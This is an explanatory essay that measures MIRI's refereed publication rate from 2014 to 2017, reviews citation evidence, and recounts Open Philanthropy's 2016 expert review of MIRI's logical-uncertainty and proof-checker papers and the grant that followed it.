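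Four researchers joined MIRI in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Taylor in August, Critch in September and Garrabrant in December (*2015 in review*, 2016). Soares left research in June to become executive director. Counting whole months gives 49 researcher-months for 2015, or 4.1 researcher-years. The team of six continued through 2016, and Ryan Carey joined in September as an assistant research fellow, a junior, fixed-term post, bringing that year's total to 6.3 researcher-years. This is consistent with MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), which gives a total of seven fellows and assistant fellows in March 2017.

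The figure for 2017 is less certain. On 31 March MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. By July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Benson-Tilsen and Demski had also joined, and LaVictoire and Taylor had left. If MIRI had seven researchers until April and nine afterwards, it averaged about 8.5 over the year. This excludes the first members of an engineering team, whose hiring MIRI (2017) announced in December.

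The table divides the refereed technical papers by these totals, with each paper under the year of its meeting.

| Year | Researcher-years | Conference papers | Per researcher-year | Conference and workshop papers | Per researcher-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.98 | 6 | 1.47 |
| 2016 | 6.3 | 3 | 0.47 | 7 | 1.11 |
| 2017 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
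| All four | 21.4 | 9 | 0.42 | 17 | 0.79 |

The overall rate depends heavily on which papers count. Counting only conference papers with a MIRI employee as first author leaves seven, for a rate of 7 ÷ 21.4 = 0.33. Excluding only the four AGI papers, which went to the least selective of the conferences, gives 5 ÷ 21.4 = 0.23. Including four technical papers from these years that reached a journal or conference after 2017 (one is still forthcoming) gives 13 ÷ 21.4 = 0.61. Also including workshop papers that never went further gives 19 ÷ 21.4 = 0.89.

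The number of researchers is also open to argument. Soares kept writing papers as director, and counting him throughout would add 2.6 researcher-years. From the summer of 2015 MIRI also paid research associates at other institutions, who contributed to several of the nine papers. If six of them worked quarter-time, they would add roughly another 3.5. These additions lower the conference rate to about 0.33. But Yudkowsky is not an author of any of the nine papers, and he spent part of the period writing for general readers. Excluding him leaves 17.4 researcher-years and a rate of 0.52.

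Under any of these rules, MIRI's output per researcher was highest in 2015 and fell as the team grew. Some delay is normal, because new researchers need time to produce results and referees need time to review them. Dividing each year's conference papers by the previous year's staff allows for this delay, but the rate still falls from 1.6 in 2015 to 0.73 in 2016 and 0.16 in 2017. Including the later journal versions makes the decline smaller but does not reverse it. Having new researchers may explain the low output in 2014, but it cannot explain why a team three times as large published no more conference papers in 2017 than MIRI did in 2014.

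MIRI's 2017 publication rate reflects a decision about what to publish as well as how much its researchers got done. MIRI had decided to write fewer papers that year, and its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that some new research would stay private until at least late 2017. Soares also predicted fewer new public results than in 2015 or 2016. In logical uncertainty, where MIRI had rated its progress as "sizable" in both years, he now expected only "weak-to-modest" progress.

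MIRI's researchers wrote a great deal that was not peer reviewed. MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, or 5.6 per researcher-year, though one "report" was a series of blog posts and people outside the staff wrote some of the others. MIRI reported that researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015, compared with four papers at archival conferences. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a post can be a single lemma or a remark, but they show that the staff were not idle despite their low rate of refereed papers.

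In 2016, Soares did his own count while explaining how few papers MIRI could have chosen to send to Open Philanthropy. He found ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The team put in about 5.6 researcher-years in that period, so it produced about 1.8 such papers per researcher-year. Only four papers appeared at archival conferences in the same period, or 0.7 per researcher-year. Preprints and reports account for much of the difference.

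### The Norwegian benchmark

The benchmark of 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year comes from Gregory Lewis, who also discounted the blog posts praising logical induction. Another commenter had complained that a few papers in two or three years was poor for a research group. Lewis replied that he had made a "very broad comparison" with academics such as Norwegian computer scientists, and that MIRI's peer-reviewed technical work seemed about on par. He would not be surprised to find groups that did better, he added, but would be slightly more surprised if they worked on AI safety.

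Lewis was a critic of MIRI and had little reason to flatter it, so his judgement deserves some weight. But his number is hard to use because he did not say what he counted as a paper, which years he looked at or how he treated papers with several authors.

The comparison depends heavily on how co-authored papers are counted. The table above counts each paper once, but many publication statistics credit each author with the whole paper. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor wrote one of the 2015 AGI papers together, so it would count three times. MIRI's staff would get about 17 credits for the nine conference papers this way. Over 24 researcher-years, including Soares's time as director, that is 0.7 per researcher-year, near the middle of Lewis's range. If the Norwegian figure instead divides each paper among its authors, MIRI's comparable figure is 0.42 or less, which is below the range.

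Teaching makes the comparison less favourable to MIRI, because university computer scientists usually teach and MIRI's researchers had no regular teaching duties. MIRI compared its research fellows to full-time faculty and its assistant fellows to postdocs, but a professor who spends half the week on research and publishes 0.5 papers a year is producing one paper per full year of research. But professors also share authorship with students who do much of the work, while MIRI had few juniors until late in the period. MIRI's staff also spent time on recruitment and events. In 2016 alone, they ran a month-long colloquium series with 18 talks and hosted six other research workshops.

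A second comparison is with doctoral students. The CRA's guide gives two or three papers for a PhD in the slower-publishing areas of computing, which is 0.4 to 0.6 a year over five years. MIRI's conference rate is in that range, so the charge that it produced far less than academics does not hold for those areas. The charge is more plausible for the faster-publishing areas.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of how much each paper contains. Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist who had visited MIRI in 2014, commented under *Tumblr on MIRI* that such counts encourage researchers to split their work into the smallest publishable pieces. "Logical Induction" fills more than 100 pages but counts as one short conference paper. Shpitser did not think this excused unfinished work, though. He wrote that significant problems often come up when mathematicians write out a result in full, so a proof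 left as a forum post is still "half-baked".

### Who cited the work

Nobody seems to have published dated citation counts for MIRI's individual papers from these years. Google Scholar gives running totals, so its current figures combine early citations with later ones from a much larger AI safety field.

The most useful collection is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, from December 2020. To help donors compare organisations, they gathered papers on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, and used software to collect citation counts from Google Scholar. Their main analysis compares the total citations of safety-focused organisations, covering about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020. They warned that the drawbacks of judging research this way are "massive", since citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper.

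Several of Riedel and Deibel's choices affect MIRI in particular. Their analysis starts in 2016, after five of MIRI's nine conference papers had appeared, and leaves out forum posts. They split a paper's citations equally among the organisations that supported it, so MIRI gets a third of those for "Safely Interruptible Agents" if DeepMind, FHI and MIRI all count. They also dated papers by formal publication, so "Cheating Death in Damascus" falls under 2020, although people had been reading and citing it since 2017. They cautioned that by 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default, so a total for the five years reflects that policy as well as interest in the earlier papers.

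Riedel and Deibel named DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, as the largest producers of technical safety research in the database. MIRI was not among them. Its own list has 19 items for 2016 and 2017, equal to about a twentieth of the 360. Citations were spread far more unevenly than that might suggest. In their Effective Altruism Forum version, Riedel and Deibel had to add a second, zoomed-in set of charts to make the smaller totals legible.

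That spread has a lot to do with subject matter. Riedel and Deibel noted that papers on the edge of AI safety, close to ordinary machine learning, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* pointed out that the database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more robust, but missed another paper by the same first author from the same year with four times as many citations. Only AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. An organisation's total can therefore depend on one or two popular machine learning papers and on who co-wrote them.

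"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, stands out for its citations. It describes how machine learning systems might cause accidents, such as by exploiting loopholes in their reward. A comment under *What Holds AI Safety Together*, an analysis of co-authorship in the field, puts the paper's citations at about 5,000. That count shows that AI researchers would cite safety work in large numbers when it concerned systems they were building, and that they did not need it to pass journal peer review first. Both points support su3su2u1's argument. MIRI released its own machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", the same year. In spring 2017, MIRI said that "Concrete Problems" had led it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers at large and more on researchers it already knew at OpenAI,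 Google Brain and DeepMind.

Including a popular survey can also distort MIRI's citation total. "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" (2017) asked machine learning researchers when they expected machines to outperform people at various tasks. Its first author, Katja Grace, runs AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI supported. According to AI Impacts' *Occasional update July 5 2018* (2018), the survey was the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017. That ranking measures attention, not citations, but the survey is also widely cited. It contains no mathematics from the agent foundations agenda, so adding its citations to MIRI's would measure interest in forecasts. Riedel and Deibel treated AI Impacts as a separate organisation, which avoids part of the problem.

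Other admirers outside MIRI's circle also mostly cited its work on risk and forecasting. When su3su2u1 denied that AI researchers took notice, Alexander pointed to the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which has three pages on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race and cites a paper by Yudkowsky. According to MIRI, a 2016 White House report on the future of AI cited its forecasting research. These citations show that people were reading about the problem MIRI worked on, but not that anyone was using its theorems.

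Some people did use the theorems, but it is hard to sort them into insiders and outsiders. The proof assistant developers who built on Kumar's formalisation had no interest in AI safety, but they used that groundwork more than the reflection principle. The philosophers who worked on the shutdown problem were outsiders judging by where they published, but their work counts as AI safety under Riedel and Deibel's test, which is whether concern about advanced AI motivated a paper. Su3su2u1 would probably have accepted the proof assistant papers as evidence of outside interest and been less sure about the rest.

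Later statistics on the field don't show how MIRI compared with academic norms, because they cover countries rather than small institutes. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found American authors on 30% of AI safety articles and 44% of the highly cited ones. Its method would still be useful here, because it counts an article as highly cited if it is in the top tenth for its year of publication, so older papers gain no advantage from their age. A fair assessment of MIRI would also have to compare logic papers with other logic papers.

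### Groups with similar budgets

Between 2015 and 2017 MIRI's budget grew from $1.65 million to $2.1 million and totaled $5.5 million, judging by figures from MIRI and MIRI (2018). In that time MIRI had eight papers at archival conferences, or one for every $690,000, and 15 with workshops included, or one for every $370,000. These figures overstate what a paper cost, because the same money paid for events, fundraising, administration and all the unrefereed work. Even so, a donor who cared mainly about refereed papers would have had reason to give elsewhere.

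The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the natural comparison because it worked on many of the same questions as MIRI, and sometimes on the same papers. It expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017 (roughly $1.7 million), somewhat less than MIRI, according to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). Its *Annual Review 2016* lists three academic papers on AI strategy alone, including one by Bostrom on openness in AI development that the journal *Global Policy* had accepted. Dividing FHI's budget by its papers would not give a fair comparison, since the money also paid for work on biological risks and technical AI safety. But FHI belonged to Oxford, and journals were ready to consider its policy papers.

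AI Impacts was far smaller. In the update that mentioned the survey's ranking, it reported a two-year grant of $100,000. Like MIRI, it published most of its research on its own website, with 31 articles and 27 blog posts in 2015. A single journal article, on a question any newspaper reader could understand, then brought it more public discussion than almost any other paper of the year received.

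## What did outside experts say when they reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had seven computer science professors and a graduate student review recent work by MIRI. The paper on a proof checker that reasons about itself impressed its reviewer. An unfinished draft got mixed reviews, and reviewers showed little enthusiasm for two papers on logical uncertainty, one of which had gaps in its main proof. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly amount it had considered giving.

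### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made on its agent foundations agenda, and whether more progress would reduce the risks from advanced AI. It chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's ITP paper on self-trust in a proof assistant, called the HOL paper below. The other four were about logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) is about how to respect logical relations between statements that nobody has yet proved. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) is about predicting long computations from the results of shorter ones. "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, is about estimating the answers to hard computations. The fifth was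 logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Two groups reviewed the papers for Open Philanthropy. The internal reviewers were its technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who were AI researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Google Brain and OpenAI. They judged how much the work would help make AI safe. The external reviewers did not have to consider AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked them whether the arguments were sound and new, how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and whether the results shed light on "good reasoning under deductive limitations". MIRI used this phrase to mean reasoning well about facts that one has not had time to work out.

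| Item | Internal reviews | External reviews | Reviews published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOL paper | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The external reviews add up to seven, though there were eight external reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. Only one outsider read the HOL paper because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone qualified. No outsider saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard about it in person and wrote their own reviews.

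Open Philanthropy published nine reviews, five external and four internal, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The document leaves out one adviser's review because the adviser did not give permission to publish it, and "Optimal Predictors" because that paper was still a draft.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter for safety, and talked often with MIRI's staff. At the end, he met for a day with the advisers and two senior colleagues, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, to compare impressions. Before the papers went out for review, Beckstead had asked MIRI to forecast what the reviewers would think.

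### The two papers on logical uncertainty

Most of the published criticism concerns "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", which approach the same problem from opposite sides.

"Inductive Coherence" starts from "coherent" probabilities, which obey the laws of probability and therefore give every theorem probability 1. No program can compute them, so earlier researchers had studied programs that revise their probabilities in rounds and become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues objected that this requirement is too weak, because a program could meet it by giving a theorem any probability until it found a proof and then switching to 1. If the theorem states the output of a long computation, the program's probability for it may be useless until the program has run the computation.

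Their stronger condition applies to lists of statements that some fast program can write out. Suppose it writes three statements for each round, and a proof exists that exactly one of the three is true. As the rounds go on, the reasoner's probabilities for the current three must get closer and closer to adding up to 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. Contradictions must also approach a probability of 0. (There is one more condition, on statements that each imply the next.)

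These rules already force the reasoner to recognise some theorems before it can prove them. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, each theorem can be grouped with two contradictions. Exactly one of the three statements is true, so the sum of their probabilities must approach 1. The probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so the probability of the theorem must approach 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the conditions. In round n it draws 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and reads the output as a list of claims. It accepts each list unless a limited search finds a conflict with what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that this process accepts it. A program that lists only theorems has some fixed chance of being drawn, so it almost certainly turns up given enough draws. Longer searches remove whatever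 conflicts with it.

The algorithm has no obvious way to learn frequencies. For example, it has no particular reason to assign a 10% probability to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi being a 7.

"Asymptotic Convergence" is about frequencies. It describes a learner that chooses among forecasters predicting the results of longer and longer computations, so it finds out which predictions were right only after longer and longer delays. The usual approach would be to follow the forecaster with the smallest total error so far, and the paper uses a series of coin tosses to show how that fails.

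Suppose the forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second 10 times before anyone sees it, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times. An honest forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, while a gambler always gives it 100%. If the error is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, the honest forecaster loses 0.25 points per prediction and the gambler loses 0 or 1. After three tails, the gambler has lost 111 points and the honest forecaster 27.75. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler's loss stays at 111 and the honest forecaster's rises to 277.75. One lucky coin outweighs all the earlier ones, so the two keep trading the lead forever.

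Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the last compared prediction has come in, so each coin counts at most once. Over many coins, the honest forecaster's average loss is 0.25 per coin and the gambler's is 0.5, so the honest one wins. The main theorem is that EvOp's predictions approach those of an optimal forecaster if one is among the candidates, though this may take an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues give limits on how long, and write that calling these limits weak is "an understatement".

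EvOp can learn that a tenth of some digits are 7s, but it isn't guaranteed to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Each paper's method therefore lacked the property the other's had, and the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible. MIRI was more interested in that incompatibility than in either algorithm.

### What the reviewers thought of each paper

The HOL paper received the most favorable review. Its external reviewer called it "exceptionally well-written" and its results "an important milestone". The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it requires both knowledge of the foundations of logic and skill in building software, and that someone in that group could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and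 Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and did not seem to have built the working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed, and said that problems with HOL itself had slowed the follow-up project.

The internal reviewers doubted that the HOL paper would make AI safer, because they did not expect practical AI systems to depend on formal proof. One described it as the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research. The other thought it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed. This reviewer had followed MIRI's ideas for some time but believed that model polymorphism, the paper's scheme for covering a chain of updates, had never appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares pointed out that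 it had appeared in a refereed paper at the 2014 AGI conference.

Open Philanthropy reported only that "Optimal Predictors" got "very mixed reviews".

"Inductive Coherence" did not excite either of its external reviewers. One thought the theorems seemed correct and the writing clear, but did not see why its conditions were the right ones. A person who has to act after a short time needs to know how far the current probability is from its final value, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could compute this in general. The algorithm was also extremely slow, with a running time double-exponential in n. The reviewer, who worked on a related topic, had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

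The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares accepted that the paper was weaker without examples and supplied one. Standard arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of a certain kind. A method that treats them as unrelated facts gives zero probability to all of them being true, so it cannot reason from them. On speed, he replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot be computed, so he counted a "doubly exponential" running time as progress.

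The internal reviewer thought "Inductive Coherence" was better written than most conference submissions but doubted that it addressed a safety problem. The paper guarantees that a reasoner will eventually exploit certain patterns. A reasoner that misses a pattern may still be perfectly safe if it knows that it is unsure. A reasoner that meets the guarantee could also be wrongly certain of something today, as long as it would correct itself given more time. The reviewer preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a standard learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go. Soares agreed that such research was valuable but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

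"Asymptotic Convergence" got the harshest reviews. One external reviewer wrote that it added "very little to what is already known" and that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks and might need a month or two to write out a correct argument. That reviewer also thought it seemed "self-defeating" to use unlimited computing power on a problem that arises from a lack of it.

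Soares agreed with nearly all of the first review, but the reviewers were not right on every point. One asked why the paper had not tried a standard method that gives each forecaster a weight and reduces it as the forecaster's errors add up. Soares replied, apparently correctly, that the coin example was built to defeat that method, which would keep shifting weight to whichever gambler had just been lucky. The other reviewer doubted the example because the honest forecaster does best on average. That is true against any one gambler, but the paper compares the honest forecaster with whichever candidate turns out best in hindsight. If one gambler always says heads and another always says tails, one of them has just won the longest run so far.

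The criticism of the paper's scholarship was sound. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that earlier work on delayed feedback assumed a limit on the delays. A reviewer pointed out that a 2013 result by Joulani, György and Szepesvári also covers delays that grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the time elapsed. The mistake remains in the revised preprint.

### The gaps in Lemma 7

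The most serious technical criticism came from the external reviewer who knew the literature on delays. The main theorem depends on Lemma 7, which is supposed to show that an optimal forecaster can never fall far behind a rival in EvOp's comparisons. The proof treats the difference between their scores as a random walk with a drift in the optimal forecaster's favour. It then uses an inequality that limits the chance of such a walk straying far in the wrong direction. The reviewer found three problems.

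- The inequality requires each step to be zero on average given what was known beforehand, once the drift has been taken out. As the paper defined it, "what was known" could reveal whether more comparisons would follow, which depends partly on the future.
- The inequality holds for a fixed threshold. The proof used a threshold that depended on the number of comparisons made so far, which is itself random.
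- The proof assumed without argument that the steps form a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through the one before.

The next lemma used the same reasoning and had the same problems. The reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established", but suspected that considerable effort would fix the proof. The reviewer suggested handling the threshold by proving the bound separately for each fixed number of comparisons.

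Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, wrote a note of clarifications, and the authors updated the preprint in September 2016. The revised version proves the lemma, now Lemma 1, by taking each possible number of comparisons separately and adding up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had suggested. In a footnote, the authors call one of the definitions "somewhat ill-defined" and give a more precise one.

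The theorem did not change, so the error was one of rigour. Still, the paper had been on arXiv since April with gaps in its proof, and they were discovered because a funder paid a specialist to read it. The other external reviewer also complained of hand-waving but did not find these errors. A conference that sent the paper to a less expert reviewer might well have accepted the proof as it stood.

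### Soares's forecasts

Beckstead asked for the chances that reviewers would find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh". The last column of this table summarizes what the reviewers wrote, since they didn't give these grades.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Meh, from both |
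| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad, from both |

Soares's forecasts of what external reviewers would say were most accurate for "Inductive Coherence". He expected most reviewers to say that it was well written and correct, but that the mathematics might not be hard and the applications were unclear. He based this on reviews from IJCAI, an AI conference. He also predicted the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications.

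His least accurate prediction was about the HOL paper. He thought most readers would not understand it and that a few would reject it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem. But with only one external reviewer, one bad forecast is weak evidence about his judgement. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, and the problems with Lemma 7 were worse than he had allowed for.

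When MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, it called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said that they mostly matched the forecasts. MIRI did not invent its explanation afterwards, because it had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, poor reviews are weak evidence that MIRI had failed, but MIRI also had no easy way to show a sceptic that it had succeeded.

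Yudkowsky went further in an email that MIRI shared before the review. He expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would make a reviewer think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult proofs as a sign of where MIRI was still "flailing around". By that standard, the difficulty that impressed the HOL paper's reviewer mattered little, and a result that a student could derive in two days might be valuable. This view is coherent, and the history of science has examples of simple ideas that were hard to find. But it makes a reviewer's estimate of difficulty nearly useless as a test, so a funder who accepted it would need another way to tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one.

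### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper a notable exception. It asked its advisers how much output the papers represented in total and, in the review's best-known line, summarized their answer as about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

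The published external reviews give this estimate only partial support. Three of the five include a figure for how long the work would take, which is well under a year for the HOL paper and anything from a day to a couple of months for "Asymptotic Convergence". The other two, both of "Inductive Coherence", give no figure. Adding time for that paper, Kosoy's draft and logical induction could easily bring the total to between one and three years. But the comparison with a graduate student is a poor fit for the HOL paper if only about 20 people could have started it.

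The verdict also covered only the work under review. If that was roughly half of the ten papers Soares counted, doubling the estimate gives two to six student-years, compared with the team's about 5.6 researcher-years of work. Only the upper end of that range would be respectable.

The advisers were more sceptical about relevance than about quality. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In the four published internal reviews, no paper rates higher than "fairly typical" compared with other approaches to safety. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

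Soares attributed most of this disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. None of the reviewed theorems bears directly on either belief, so better papers of the same kind would not have resolved the disagreement.

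Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It wrote that it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

The grant was still the largest MIRI had received, and most of the reasons for it had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values early and in detail. It expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field, and thought it healthy to have a group looking for ways standard approaches could fail. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, too. Christiano had thought about these topics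 for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood the case for it better.

Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was similar in size to those it expected to give strong, though not the strongest, academic researchers in the area. Open Philanthropy warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, and the grant was not an endorsement of the papers.

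### Was it a fair test?

MIRI's defenders argued, with good reason, that the papers chosen for review were a poor guide to MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff so that it could judge what an additional researcher might contribute, and it wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have co-written. These were sensible aims for a funder deciding whether to pay for new hires.

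The two sides also understood the list differently. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result because MIRI was interested in how the two approaches clashed. His list of top results also included the grain of truth paper, which was about to appear at UAI. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, higher than he gave any paper they read. Soares later said that Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria. He did not name them, though the paper builds on MIRI's joint work with Christiano. As a result, four of the five published external reviews cover the two papers that Soares had counted as one result.

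Soares said that if technical impressiveness were the only criterion, he might have sent the grain of truth paper and Critch's paper on Löb's theorem. A leading logic journal later published Critch's paper, which suggests that it would have done well. It is less certain that the grain of truth paper would have, because it did not include all its proofs and its central claim later needed correction, and a reviewer as careful as the one who read Lemma 7 might have noticed these problems.

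Gregory Lewis, the critic who had compared MIRI's output with that of Norwegian computer scientists, thought MIRI had made a mistake in choosing which papers to send. He argued that doubts about the technical quality of its work were well known, so it should have sent whatever academics would rate most highly. Soares blamed a miscommunication. He had told Beckstead that the two papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but he believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be weak evidence. He was then surprised by how much weight Open Philanthropy gave to the internal reviews of the same papers.

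Some readers thought the comparison with a graduate student was based on the number of papers. Steinhardt, one of the internal reviewers, replied that this was "definitely not our process". Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had decided to donate to MIRI that year, objected that the comparison was unfair. He thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford, and that much of its contribution was in stating new problems precisely, after which the solutions may be easy. Steinhardt answered that the reviewers had cared about this too, and quoted the external reviewers' questions about whether the definitions suited the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted the point but remained more inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

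The objection that the reviewers lacked context is strongest for the two logical uncertainty papers. Soares said that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week, and that the real achievement was Garrabrant's discovery that the methods needed for two natural goals did not combine. Reviewers who saw one paper at a time could hardly have noticed this. One of them judged "Asymptotic Convergence" accurately but wrongly predicted that its methods and results would not lead to significant future work. MIRI posted *Logical Induction* within days of the grant announcement. It does what the two earlier papers had tried to do separately, and Soares said it grew directly out of them.

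Lewis did not accept that a lack of context fully explained the result. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. Lewis wrote that if MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, its prospects of working with the wider AI community "look grim". He said that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

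Soares took much of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific AI failure each piece of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares found that he had not conveyed many of his ideas. Much of the 100 hours had therefore been wasted.

This plausibly explains why Dewey remained unconvinced that the agenda mattered for safety, and Christiano's relative optimism fits with it. But it does not answer the external reviewers' technical criticisms. Reviewers could see that the proof of Lemma 7 was incomplete, or that a paper had misdescribed earlier work on delays, without knowing why MIRI cared about long computations.

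## Why did MIRI publish so much outside journals and conferences?

MIRI's leaders often said they wanted more refereed papers. But they saw papers mainly as a way to reach outsiders and did most of their thinking in conversation and on forums, so writing for referees tended to come last. A shortage of writers explains much of the record up to 2015 but much less afterwards. MIRI's later decision to keep research private had a different motive.

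### The debate of 2011 and 2012

People at MIRI were already arguing about journals when it was still called the Singularity Institute. In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director later that year, argued for publishing in them in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He noted that after ten years the institute had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, unlike almost every other research group of its age. He thought journal articles would impress donors who knew the difference between journals and conferences, and would make the institute look less like a cult. He also thought a short article with proper references could explain why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, sparing readers dozens of blog posts. Researchers who ignored unreviewed work might read the institute's journal articles, and some might find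 mistakes in them.

He warned that an author would have to read hundreds of papers, most of them useless, and learn to write as journals expect. He advised finding a co-author with an academic post and starting with less prestigious journals. After a few successes, he wrote, *The Journal of Philosophy* might be possible, but readers should not get their hopes up. Eight years later that journal accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", which Soares had written with an academic philosopher.

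In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted a much shorter opposing list, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that website articles seemed to have had more readers and done more good than journal articles. He added that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, that journals were unreceptive to novelty, and that it was easier to work with established academics and influence what they published.

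One reader offered some evidence for the first point. A philosophy dissertation from Rutgers, then ranked second in the world, named Yudkowsky's self-published "Creating Friendly AI" as one of three inspirations, alongside works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Others defended journals. One argued that referees turn a fairly good paper into a very good one and stop authors from describing earlier work selectively, which matters most to readers who don't know the subject. Someone brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints that he did not write for a journal. Another reader replied that other mathematicians had published the proof in refereed form, and that the Clay prize committee had waited until it had stood unchallenged for years before offering him the prize.

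Another comment suggested a division of labour in which the Future of Humanity Institute would write for journals and the Singularity Institute would not. Something like this happened in 2014, when three of MIRI's four journal and magazine pieces had a co-author from the Future of Humanity Institute.

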